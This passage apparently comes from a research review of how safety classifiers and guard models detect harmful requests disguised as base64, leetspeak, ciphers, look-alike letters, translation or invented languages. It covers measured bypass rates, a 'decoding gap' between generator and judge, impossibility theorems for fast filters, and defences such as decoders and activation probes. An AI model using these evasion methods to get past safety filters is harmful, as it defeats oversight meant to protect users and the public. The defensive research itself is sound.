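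A general model's accuracy as a judge also depends on how the operator words the instruction. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on plain text. GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with the shortest, which only asked whether the prompt was harmful, and 86.1% accurate with a longer one that mentioned usage policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the longer one, rising from 74.5% to 84.5%. The researchers used the short instruction for every model, so Claude's plain-text scores, and perhaps its scores on encodings, are lower than they would be with a better instruction.

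Judges also take longer. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about $1.05 per thousand prompts, while PIGuard, a small detector, averaged 0.21 seconds and cost about $0.07. GPT-5 nano was the cheapest judge with high discrimination on encodings. It cost about the same as PIGuard, at roughly $0.06 per thousand prompts, but averaged 1.81 seconds per prompt.

A more expensive general model may not improve detection on plain text. Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model, caught 94.9% of ordinary harmful requests with no false alarms on 300 harmless ones. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Guard models' weakness on ciphers is therefore more likely to come from trouble decoding them than from poor judgment about harm.

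### Six judges and five disguises

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three models from the Chinese GLM series, and Jev, a judge from the company TypeSafe AI. The operator defines Jev's questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

All six judges answered the same five questions about 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Four were yes-or-no, such as whether the message sought help with breaking the law, and the fifth asked for a severity rating from 0 to 3. A harmful-request probability of 0.70 or more led to a block, and one between 0.35 and 0.70 led to human review. A severity of 2 or more turned a review into a block. Li and colleagues counted a request as flagged unless the judge passed it.

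They then disguised the harmful requests and measured a bypass rate, the share of requests flagged in plain text that the judge passed once they were disguised. Unlike a miss rate, it excludes requests the judge missed in plain text. If a judge flags 80 of 100 plain requests and passes 8 of those 80 in base64, its bypass rate is 10%. Its miss rate on the base64 requests could be as high as 28%, because it may also miss the other 20.

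A judge can give different verdicts on identical text, so a bypass may not be due to the disguise. To measure this inconsistency, the researchers sent each undisguised request twice more and counted how often the resulting action changed.

| Judge | Harmful flagged, plain text | Harmless flagged, plain text | Action changed on repeat | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% | 0.7 s |
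| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% | 23.9 s |

The disguises were leetspeak, base64, invisible characters between the letters, look-alike letters and translation into Chinese. Between 8% and 14% of the Chinese requests got past each of the six judges, and the differences were too small to rank them. Of the other four disguises, base64 and leetspeak got past Jev most often, at 10% and 9%. Jev was the only judge that caught every request with look-alike letters.

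Jev's verdicts change spontaneously 1% of the time, and leetspeak and base64 clearly have larger effects than that. But Jev had flagged only 79 plain requests, so a 10% bypass rate represents eight requests, and the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 19%. For GLM-5.1, a bypass rate of 8% would be no higher than its ordinary inconsistency.

The comparison with repeats is somewhat too strict, though, because the repeat figure includes any change of action, such as from block to review, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A bypass is a change from flagged to passed on a harmful request. A judge that changes its action 8% of the time on repeat might pass far fewer than 8% of the harmful requests it had flagged. A better baseline would be the share of flagged harmful requests that the judge passes when it receives them again unaltered.

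It is unclear from these bypass rates whether the judges decoded the requests, because Li and colleagues report no results for encoded harmless requests. This matters most for Jev, which had the most false alarms on plain text. Elsewhere in the study, two forgeries of Jev's input format raised its estimated probability of a jailbreak by 0.15 and 0.10. If Jev also treats look-alike letters as a sign of an attack, it could have blocked every request written with them without decoding it.

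The study also cannot show how much judges improve on surface classifiers for encoded text, because it tested Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 only on tasks with a single yes-or-no answer. The moderation test with the five disguises was not one of those tasks. The base64 version included a line naming the encoding, so the judges did not have to identify it.

### A gap created by the translator

The Chinese results looked very different at first. Jev had a bypass rate of 8%, while the language-model judges had rates between 23% and 38%. Li and colleagues then discovered that the model translating the requests had silently refused 43% of them. They retried with stricter instructions and other models until they had all 100 translations. The gap then disappeared, with every judge's bypass rate between 8% and 14%.

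The paper does not explain exactly how the refusals produced the gap. The simplest explanation is that the judges received the translator's refusal messages in place of the harmful requests. A refusal message is harmless, so a judge would be right to pass it, but the test would count that as a bypass. For example, a judge that passed half of the refusals and 10% of the real translations would have a bypass rate of 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 27%.

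If so, Jev's low rate in the first run came partly from flagging harmless refusals. A judge with more false alarms would have looked more robust because of an error in the test.

Any language model that disguises a request can also alter its meaning. Waibl and colleagues checked their translations into less common languages and dropped 74 that still failed after five attempts. Encodings such as base64 are less prone to this problem because a short program can encode the request and then decode it to confirm that it is intact.

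### What written reasoning adds

None of these studies ran the same judge on encoded text with reasoning on and off. BELLS limited its judges to one-digit answers, and BELLS-O kept reasoning to a minimum. Li and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed. Waibl and colleagues tested the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's reasoning judge, but only on plain text, where it caught 89.0% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

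On ordinary text, the best-controlled evidence suggests that written reasoning does not improve classification. Na took 127,465 training examples, each with a verdict and a written explanation, and trained models either on both or on the verdict alone. The explanations made almost no difference for a small Llama model. For T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, they lowered the average F1 score from 80.02 to 72.97. LeanGuard, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, scored 82.90. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, scored 82.05 with one billion parameters and 82.50 with three billion.

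Two further measurements suggest that the reasoning guard's verdict was usually determined before it wrote its explanation. Na trained a probe on the guard's internal activations at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the explanation. In the example shown, the probe gave nearly the same result near the start of the explanation as at the verdict. When the guard generated several new explanations for the same input, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

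These findings may not apply to disguised text, because none of the datasets in the evaluation tests encodings. They include ToxicChat, HarmBench and XSTest, and the task is to judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful or whether a reply is a refusal. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results. The paper also cites earlier work that found written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks, which would include decoding a cipher.

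Na separates the information in a text from the computation needed to use it. Let X be the text, Y the correct label and R the written reasoning. Because the model produces R from X alone,

I(Y; R | X) = 0

which means that someone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from R. The string "onxr n pnxr" already determines "bake a cake", so writing out the decoded words adds no information. But a model may be unable to use the hidden words until it has written them down. For readable English, this step is unnecessary. For an unfamiliar cipher, it could decide the verdict.

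The same two measurements could test whether a guard model can decode a request without writing out the decoded text. If it can, a probe should predict the verdict before the explanation begins, as it did with ordinary text. If the guard has to write out the decoded text, the probe should predict little until the decoded words appear, and new explanations should change the verdict more often when the decoding goes wrong.

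The BELLS-O results suggest that strong models can recognise common encodings with little or no written reasoning. GPT-5.4 achieved a discrimination of 0.90 while averaging 0.94 seconds per prompt, which leaves little time for a long explanation. A non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast caught 94.4% of the harmful encoded requests but also flagged 27% of the harmless ones.

GPT-5 mini caught only 29.0% of harmful encoded requests, while the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 nano caught 93.6%. Waibl and colleagues do not explain the difference, but unequal reasoning may be the cause. Nano took almost twice as long per prompt (1.81 seconds against 0.95), and 372 of its replies reached the length limit before giving a verdict, while none of mini's did. One would expect both results if nano was still reasoning and mini was not, but other differences between the models could also be responsible.

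Written reasoning should matter more for encodings that are rare online than for the five in BELLS-O, which are all well known. In Prabhakar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 needed written steps to decode the less common letter shifts. A judge that can output only one digit might therefore do well on the BELLS-O encodings but fail on a cipher it could have decoded by writing out the steps.

Operators have to weigh that possible gain against the cost. Na estimates the cost of a reasoning guard relative to a single-pass classifier as at least

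(T + 1) × (size of the guard ÷ size of the classifier)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, a guard of 1.24 billion parameters and a classifier of 395 million, this gives 101 × 3.1, or about 320. The formula overstates the difference in computation because it treats each new token as another full pass over the prompt, whereas most systems store their earlier work and reuse it. The delay is harder to avoid, since the guard has to produce its tokens one after another. Decoding can also take thousands of tokens, as it did for o4-mini in Hou and colleagues' tests.

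A direct test would give one judge the same harmful and harmless requests, in both common and rare encodings, with reasoning off and then on. It would need more requests than most existing studies use. Suppose reasoning raised detection from 70% to 80% while false alarms stayed at 5%, so that the difference between the two rates rose from 65 to 75 percentage points. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each condition, that gain would be about 1.5 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. With 500 of each, it would be more than three standard errors.

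## When the generator can read what the judge cannot

A judge does little harm by passing a request that neither it nor the generator can decode, because the generator cannot act on it. The main risk comes from requests in the decoding gap, which the generator can decode but the judge cannot. A judge that decodes half of all disguised requests may be good enough for a generator that decodes the same half, but not for one that decodes them all.

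### Where the gap comes from

Operators want a judge to cost less and respond faster than the model it protects. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists both among the basic requirements for a guard. This usually means using a smaller model, and smaller models can decode fewer encodings. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the general models underlying the guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 encodings. Llama could not decode 12 of them at all, and Mistral could not decode 14. The guards blocked at most 2 in 100 harmful requests written in any of the true ciphers.

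The same difference appears within a single model family. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

Training can widen the gap between what the generator and the judge can read. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's broad pretraining teaches it to follow unusual text, such as base64, that its narrower safety training does not cover. They used it to explain why generators fail to refuse, but it also fits a guard model whose labelled examples are nearly all in plain language.

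A judge usually has less time to reason than the generator, so it can fail to decode a request that the generator decodes, even when both are copies of the same model.

The generator may also have code tools that the judge lacks. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that such tools can compensate for the mistakes language models make when they transform text themselves.

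Finally, the judge may receive less of the conversation than the generator, and may not see the message that defined an invented language such as "zelp u morrit". Giarrusso and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested defences on single messages. In the 1,364 conversations they collected, users made an average of 2.95 adversarial attempts each.

### How large the gap can be

Suppose the generator decodes a share g of harmful disguised requests and the judge decodes a share j of the same requests. If both decode a share b, the gap is g − b. The overlap b cannot be larger than the smaller of g and j. It also cannot be less than g + j − 1, because two shares that add up to more than 100% have to overlap. The gap therefore has a lower and an upper bound:

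max(0, g − j) ≤ gap ≤ min(g, 1 − j)

With g = 0.9 and j = 0.6, the gap is between 0.30 and 0.40. If the two models' failures are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The table shows what happens to 100 requests.

| Overlap between the models | Both decode | Generator only | Judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent failures | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
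| As small as possible | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The judge fails to decode 40 requests in every row. If it passes them all, its miss rate is always 40%, but the generator can act on 30 to 40 of the missed requests, depending on the row.

Some judges flag part of what they cannot read. If this judge flags half of it at random, the count in the independent case falls from 36 requests to 18. But if the judge also fails to decode 40% of harmless encoded requests, it wrongly flags half of those, or 20% of all harmless encoded requests.

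This doesn't improve the judge's discrimination, which is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. Suppose the judge decodes a share j of requests, gives the right verdict on all of those, and flags a share f of the rest. Its detection rate is j + f(1 − j) and its false alarm rate is f(1 − j), so the difference is always j. In the example, detection rises from 60% to 80% and false alarms rise from 0% to 20%, so discrimination stays at 0.60.

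At f = 1, the judge blocks every message it cannot read, so the gap no longer lets harmful requests through, but the judge also blocks all the harmless messages it cannot read. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed this extreme in generators when they gave four models requests in two encodings that the models could not decode at all. The models refused nearly all of the requests, both harmful and harmless.

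The bounds also show that average skill is not enough to choose a judge by, because a judge that decodes more requests can still protect a given generator less well. If the generator decodes 90% of requests, a judge that decodes 55%, all of which the generator can also decode, leaves a gap of 35%. A judge that decodes 60%, including the 10% that the generator cannot decode, leaves a gap of 40%.

How often the judge and generator fail on the same requests depends on why the judge fails. Long messages and rare ciphers are difficult for most models, so both tend to fail on them, and the share of requests that only the generator can read stays near its lower bound. A missing word list raises that share, because the judge then fails on requests that the generator decodes easily.

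Guards of similar size can also fail on different text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested full-width characters, wide versions of ordinary letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese text. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests in this form, and WildGuard blocked none. The researchers could not establish what either guard had decoded, so these results suggest but do not show that the guards differ in what they can read.

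An average over several encodings can hide a large gap between the generator and the judge on one of them. Suppose half of all requests are in base64, which both models always decode, and half are in a rare cipher, which the generator decodes 80% of the time and the judge 20%. Overall, the generator again decodes 90% of requests and the judge 60%. If their failures are independent, the generator can decode a request that the judge cannot in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cipher requests and no base64 requests, or 32% of all requests. But users choose their encoding, and someone who keeps trying may settle on the cipher. For that user, 64% is the better estimate of the risk.

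Overlap matters less as the generator approaches perfect decoding. At g = 1, the generator can decode every request that the judge cannot, so both bounds equal 1 − j. GPT-5.5 has reached 100% on the single enciphered words in GardenBench, though longer messages in unnamed ciphers are harder.

### When a missed request does no harm

The calculation treats a request as harmless if neither model can decode it. A study of generators without a separate classifier gives some support to this assumption. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, wrote each of 300 harmful requests in plain text and six altered forms, for 2,100 prompts. Five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, produced 10,500 replies.

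Maddula sorted the replies into four groups: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. In a comprehension failure, the model answered a different question, mistook the request for something harmless, or wrongly described the text as unreadable.

When requests were in plain text, 22.9% of the models' replies were harmful. In base64, only 0.1% were harmful and 65.6% were comprehension failures. In leetspeak, 2.4% were harmful and 36.5% were comprehension failures. With invisible characters, 17.2% were harmful and only 0.7% were comprehension failures.

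If Maddula had counted only harmful replies, the models would have appeared much safer on base64 than on plain text. Maddula looked at the 343 cases in which a model had given a harmful reply to a plain request. When the same models received the same requests in base64, 299 replies were comprehension failures, 34 were safe, 10 were indeterminate and none were harmful. In leetspeak, 242 were comprehension failures, 67 were safe and 26 were harmful.

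Some of the mistaken replies were fluent. Mistral 7B claimed to have decoded a base64 request for help with a cyberattack, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A judge that allowed this request would have made an error, but the user would have received no help with the attack.

The five models differed greatly, as the table shows. All figures are percentages of replies.

| Model | Plain text: harmful | Leetspeak: harmful | Leetspeak: not understood | Base64: harmful | Base64: not understood |
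|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 37.0 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 0 | 42.0 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 8.3 | 84.3 | 0 | 96.7 |

Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful replies in the study. It complied with almost every plain request, so little besides its inability to decode base64 stopped it from complying with the base64 requests. Gemma 2 9B understood far more of the base64 requests but still gave almost no harmful replies to them.

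This suggests that better decoding need not lead to harm if the generator refuses what it decodes. If it refuses a share r of the requests in the gap, the share of all requests that get a harmful reply is gap × (1 − r). With a gap of 0.36 and r = 0.5, that share is 0.18.

However, Gemma 2 may not have understood every request it answered safely. Maddula counted short refusals as safe, and a model can refuse a string without decoding it, as the four models in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' test did. Maddula's study has no harmless controls that could show whether Gemma 2 decoded the requests it refused.

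The comprehension failure rates may also be too high. Another language model assigned most of the labels, and a human annotator who checked 29 comprehension failures in leetspeak, base64 and a mixed disguise confirmed only 19. The annotator considered six of the others safe and two harmful. Maddula also ran the models with compressed weights, which may have made them worse at decoding. These problems affect the exact rates more than the main pattern, since harmful compliance with base64 was close to zero in all five models.

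### Why this protection weakens

Improving a generator's ability to decode text also removes the accidental protection of not understanding encoded requests. In an early example from 2023, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful prompts in base64. 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were too unclear to classify, and 3% were harmful. GPT-4, the more capable model, gave no unclear replies, and 34% of its replies were harmful.

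Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called "safety-capability parity". They also expected that a successor to GPT-4 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. Recent models decode ciphers that are much rarer than ROT13.

Zhu and colleagues measured the same trend across five Claude models by putting harmless biology questions through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Better decoding was part of the reason. On one set of questions, the researchers checked three models' transcripts and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and performance.

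A generator that decodes a request may still answer it less well than it would in plain text. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model carries out a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% of its performance. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on such losses in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. They studied only one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, but the trend was consistent enough to justify the advice.

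They also ran the jailbreaks against a classifier Anthropic had deployed, this time with 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the ciphers got almost nothing past it. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the generator's accuracy by about a third. This fits a decoding gap limited to a few difficult codes. The test doesn't show whether the classifier failed to decode those messages or decoded them and misjudged the content.

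Judges improve too, but a small judge may take longer to learn a given encoding than a large generator does. If so, the gap for that encoding would widen before it narrowed. For example, if g and j went from 0.1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, and then to 1 and 0.9, the gap would start at 10%, rise to between 80% and 90%, and fall back to 10%.

The BELLS-O results suggest that common encodings such as base64 may be near the end of this process for the best judges. A cipher that only the newest generators can decode would be in the middle.

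### A limit on fast filters

Developers can narrow the gap for any encoding they know about. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, no fast filter can be guaranteed to close it for every possible disguise.

Their main theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough not to keep repeating a few of them. For every such source, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts with two properties:

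- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

Such a filter flags adversarial and innocent prompts at almost the same rate, so if it passes nearly all the innocent prompts, it also passes nearly all the adversarial ones. Flagging strange formats would not help, because the adversarial prompts look ordinary to a filter this fast.

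The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve, even on many processors at once. The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot use the model's architecture and weights while it is running, though its developers may have sent the model any number of prompts during training.

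An operator could avoid the speed condition by giving the judge as much computing time as the generator. Ball and colleagues object that the operator would then have to work out how to align the judge. That concern is fair, but a model that only returns verdicts gives users less to exploit than one that answers their questions. The larger obstacle is probably that such a judge could double the computing needed for each request.

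The theorem's main limitation is that it proves only that vulnerable models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial model is vulnerable, and it gives no estimate of how often a real classifier would fail. A classifier could block 95% of actual attacks without contradicting the theorem.

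Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to take more than $60 million.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the speed difference matters in real systems, not only in models invented for a proof. They started from a similar impossibility result and designed prompts that the target model could decode but a filter with less computing power could not. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues' summary, these prompts got past four production systems and fourteen open-weight guards, although operators may have changed the production systems since then.

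Two further theorems by Ball and colleagues cover models that cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Against such models, even a filter slower than the model fails, as long as its running time is polynomial, which is a broad limit. These results matter mainly if someone has tampered with the model or if the model is deceptive. An ordinary user of a commercial service would not normally have such a key.

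Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on filters that check replies. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm, such that the second model's replies are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the filter has no access to the definition of harm, and the researchers note that checking replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is more relevant to a business plan with hidden consequences than to a reply that openly gives dangerous instructions.

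They conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. This follows from their theorems if "safety" means a guarantee against every possible prompt. It does not follow that external filters are of little use, because the theorems do not address how much a filter reduces harm in practice.

### Codes that the filter does not know

Glukhov and colleagues reached a different impossibility result, based on secret codes. Suppose a filter allows "bake a cake" and forbids "bake a pie", but the user and the generator have agreed that "cake" means "pie". A filter that doesn't know the code cannot tell whether "bake a cake" is the allowed message or the forbidden one in disguise.

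Their theorem extends this to every possible reply up to a fixed length. Let S be the set of all such replies and P the set that the filter permits. Under their assumptions, there are only two possibilities:

P = ∅ or P = S

The filter must either block everything or allow everything, because any permitted reply could be the coded form of a forbidden one.

The result assumes that an encoded reply counts as forbidden if its plain version is forbidden and the user can decode it, that the generator can apply any reversible rule the user gives it, and that the filter has no access to the rule the user chose.

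Real models do not fully meet the second condition because they make mistakes with complicated rules, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a code interpreter could remove this limitation. The third condition may fail if the judge receives the whole conversation. A user who teaches the generator a code has to describe it somewhere, and the theorem assumes that the judge has not seen this description.

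The first condition is also much stricter than any rule an operator would use. It forbids any reply that could be a coded message, however unlikely. "Bake a cake" is nearly always meant literally, and a practical filter can take that into account. The theorem rules out certainty about what a reply means, but a filter that estimates probabilities can still catch most harmful replies if few users have set up a code.

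Glukhov and colleagues make a weaker argument about prompts. Some prompts contain programs or instructions that work like programs, and by Rice's theorem, no method can determine the behaviour of every program from its text. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input. In practice, though, it is hard to predict what a complicated program will do without running it, as antivirus developers have long known.

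The broadest claim is that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by adapting Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* and gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt.

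The proof seems to establish less than this. The statement it shows to be unprovable concerns the length of the shortest program that can output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. It would take a further argument to show that such a prompt gets past a guardrail. The claim also cannot hold for every set of guardrails, since a set that blocked all prompts would be useless but impossible to evade.

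## Decoding first, reading activations and checking the reply

No fast filter is guaranteed to close the decoding gap, but operators can narrow it. A judge decodes less well than the generator because it is smaller, has less time to reason, lacks code tools or receives less of the conversation. The four remedies below address different causes, so an operator may need more than one.

| Remedy | Cause it removes | Added cost | What still gets through |
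|---|---|---|---|
| Decode before classifying | Missing skill or tools, for the encodings on a list | Milliseconds | Unlisted ciphers and invented languages |
| Activation probe | Smaller model, missing messages, missing tools | Almost no computing, but needs access to the generator's internals | Requests the probe misjudges |
| Check the reply | The need to decode the prompt | Another check, after the generator has done its work | Encoded replies |
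| Refer some requests to a reasoning judge | Too little time to reason | Seconds for each referred request | Requests that nothing refers |

### Decoders in front of a guard model

Reflex-Guard's preprocessing decodes only base64. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put three decoders in front of the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B. They developed the system with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant uses a language model.

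The system first tries to decode the whole prompt from base64 into text. This fails on most normal words. "Cake", for example, contains only legal base64 characters, but decoding it gives bytes that do not form valid text. A language detector then checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which guard models handle poorly. If it is, the system sends the prompt to Google Translate. Otherwise, the system shifts the letters along the alphabet until the detector recognises English.

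Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. They trained about four million added parameters and left the original eight billion unchanged.

They tested 22,669 prompts: 1,879 harmful prompts, each written in plain text and in ten jailbreak formats, plus 2,000 harmless prompts. Three of the formats were base64, a shift cipher and Zulu. The other seven used techniques such as role-play, fixed templates and program code. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each system blocked.

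| Format | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Shift cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten formats | 57.48% | 94.05% |

The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 92.09%, but its results section uses 94.05% throughout.

Decoding cannot account for all of this improvement. Llama Guard blocked 81.64% of the same prompts in plain text, so a perfect base64 decoder would have raised its detection rate only to that level, not to 98.74%. The rest must have come from the fine-tuning.

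Yang and colleagues measured the effects of the decoders and the fine-tuning separately. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65% of the jailbreak prompts. Adding only the decoders raised that to 76.23%, adding only the fine-tuning raised it to 92.31%, and adding both raised it to 94.05%. The decoders therefore added 18.6 percentage points by themselves but only 1.7 on top of the fine-tuning.

The decoders alone produced almost all the improvement that decoding could. If all three disguised formats had reached the plain-text rate of 81.64%, the average over ten formats would have risen by about 20.5 points.

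The small gain after fine-tuning is weak evidence that an operator can skip the decoders, because the fine-tuned guard probably learned to react to the formats themselves. Without decoders, it blocked 92.31% of prompts across the ten formats. Even if it blocked every prompt in the other seven, it must have blocked at least 74% of those in base64, the shift cipher and Zulu. Its training data included all three, and every training example that Yang and colleagues describe ended with the label "unsafe". Such training doesn't teach a guard to distinguish an encoded cake recipe from an encoded threat. The test could not show whether the guard blocks harmless encoded prompts, because all 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain text.

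The evidence that the decoders themselves helped is more convincing. The original Llama Guard hardly ever flagged prompts in base64 or the shift cipher, so when it blocked a decoded prompt, it was most likely responding to the decoded words rather than to the encoding.

Yang and colleagues report false alarms only as part of a combined score:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

If the score uses the detection rates given above, DecipherGuard's 96.44% implies a false alarm rate of about 1.1%, or 22 of the 2,000 harmless prompts. The same calculation gives 0.1% for Llama Guard with only the decoders and 0.9% with only the fine-tuning, so most of the false alarms came from the fine-tuning. A rate of 1.1% would mean 11,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, which is too many for most services.

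The decoders added 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's median time of 333 milliseconds. Trying different shifts took nearly all of that added time, while base64 decoding took 0.2 milliseconds. These medians probably don't reflect the wait for Google Translate, since fewer than one prompt in ten was in Zulu.

### Repairing altered spelling

Software can also undo altered spelling before classification. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters that gives separate verdicts on hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Before the classifier runs, a program they call a canonicalizer replaces look-alike Cyrillic and Greek letters with Latin ones, closes up spaced-out letters, shortens runs of a repeated character and turns leetspeak back into letters. It leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged.

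Górski and colleagues altered 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the five verdicts on each prompt changed.

| Alteration | Verdicts changed, no canonicalizer | Verdicts changed, with canonicalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accent marks | 2.6% | 2.6% |
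| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The canonicalizer does not restore accent marks, because doing so requires guesswork. The Polish word "sad", for example, could mean "orchard" or be "sąd" (court) without its accent. The canonicalizer was also much less effective against combined alterations than against most single ones.

The classifier had already trained on three of the six alterations: look-alike letters, leetspeak and missing accents. The test therefore probably understates how much the canonicalizer helps, because the classifier could already handle some of those changes without it. The largest improvement was on repeated characters, which the classifier had not trained on. A more serious weakness is that the same team wrote both the alterations and the canonicalizer that reverses them. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show how the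 canonicalizer would perform against someone trying to get around it.

A changed verdict is also not necessarily an error. The classifier's average F1 score over the five categories was only 0.496 on the unaltered prompts, so some of its original verdicts were wrong. The score fell to 0.405 with the alterations and recovered to 0.473 with the canonicalizer. Nearly all of the prompts were harmful, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms on harmless text with unusual spelling.

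### Why a decoder cannot cover an invented language

A decoder needs a rule to apply and a way to tell whether the result is right. For a shift cipher, DecipherGuard can try every possible rule and identify the right one, because normally only one produces English.

Developers can't program a decoder for an invented language in advance, because its word list exists only in one conversation. Getting readable English doesn't show that the decoding is correct either, because any English word list produces it. For example, "Zelp u morrit" becomes "bake a cake" with one list and "wash a coat" with another, and a language detector would accept both.

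An operator could write a program to collect definitions from earlier messages, but it would need a language model to recognise them all, because users can define a word in a table, through a translated example or with a passing hint. This decoder would in effect be a judge that receives the whole conversation.

### Using the generator's own understanding

The generator has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer, so its internal state should carry information about that meaning. An activation probe tries to detect this information. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the same logistic regression formula as Reflex-Guard. Its inputs are the generator's activations, the numbers that each layer produces at every token, rather than the output of a small embedding model.

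If the generator decodes "onxr n pnxr", its activations can contain information about baking. If it cannot decode the text, the probe has nothing to detect and the generator has no request to act on. The probe and the generator should therefore fail on the same requests, leaving little or no decoding gap. Earlier messages and code tool results also affect the activations because they are part of the generator's input.

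Probes need very little computation because the generator already produces the activations they read. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested whether probes depend on the generator's understanding in this way. They trained several probes to detect harmful requests about biology from the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on plain text. They then applied the probes to text in five ciphers that are rare in training data. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama to understand the ciphers and repeated the test without retraining the probes.

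They measured the results by AUROC, another name for the AUC that Lees and colleagues used. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Across four kinds of probe and five ciphers, the AUROC was between 57% and 67% before the model learned the ciphers, and between 96% and 99% afterwards. On plain text, He and colleagues' own probe reached 99.90%.

This is strong evidence for the basic idea, because the probes and the ciphers stayed the same and only the model's ability to decode changed. It also fits the finding that Zhang, Feng and colleagues could not get usable probe readings on ciphers from guard models that mostly could not decode them.

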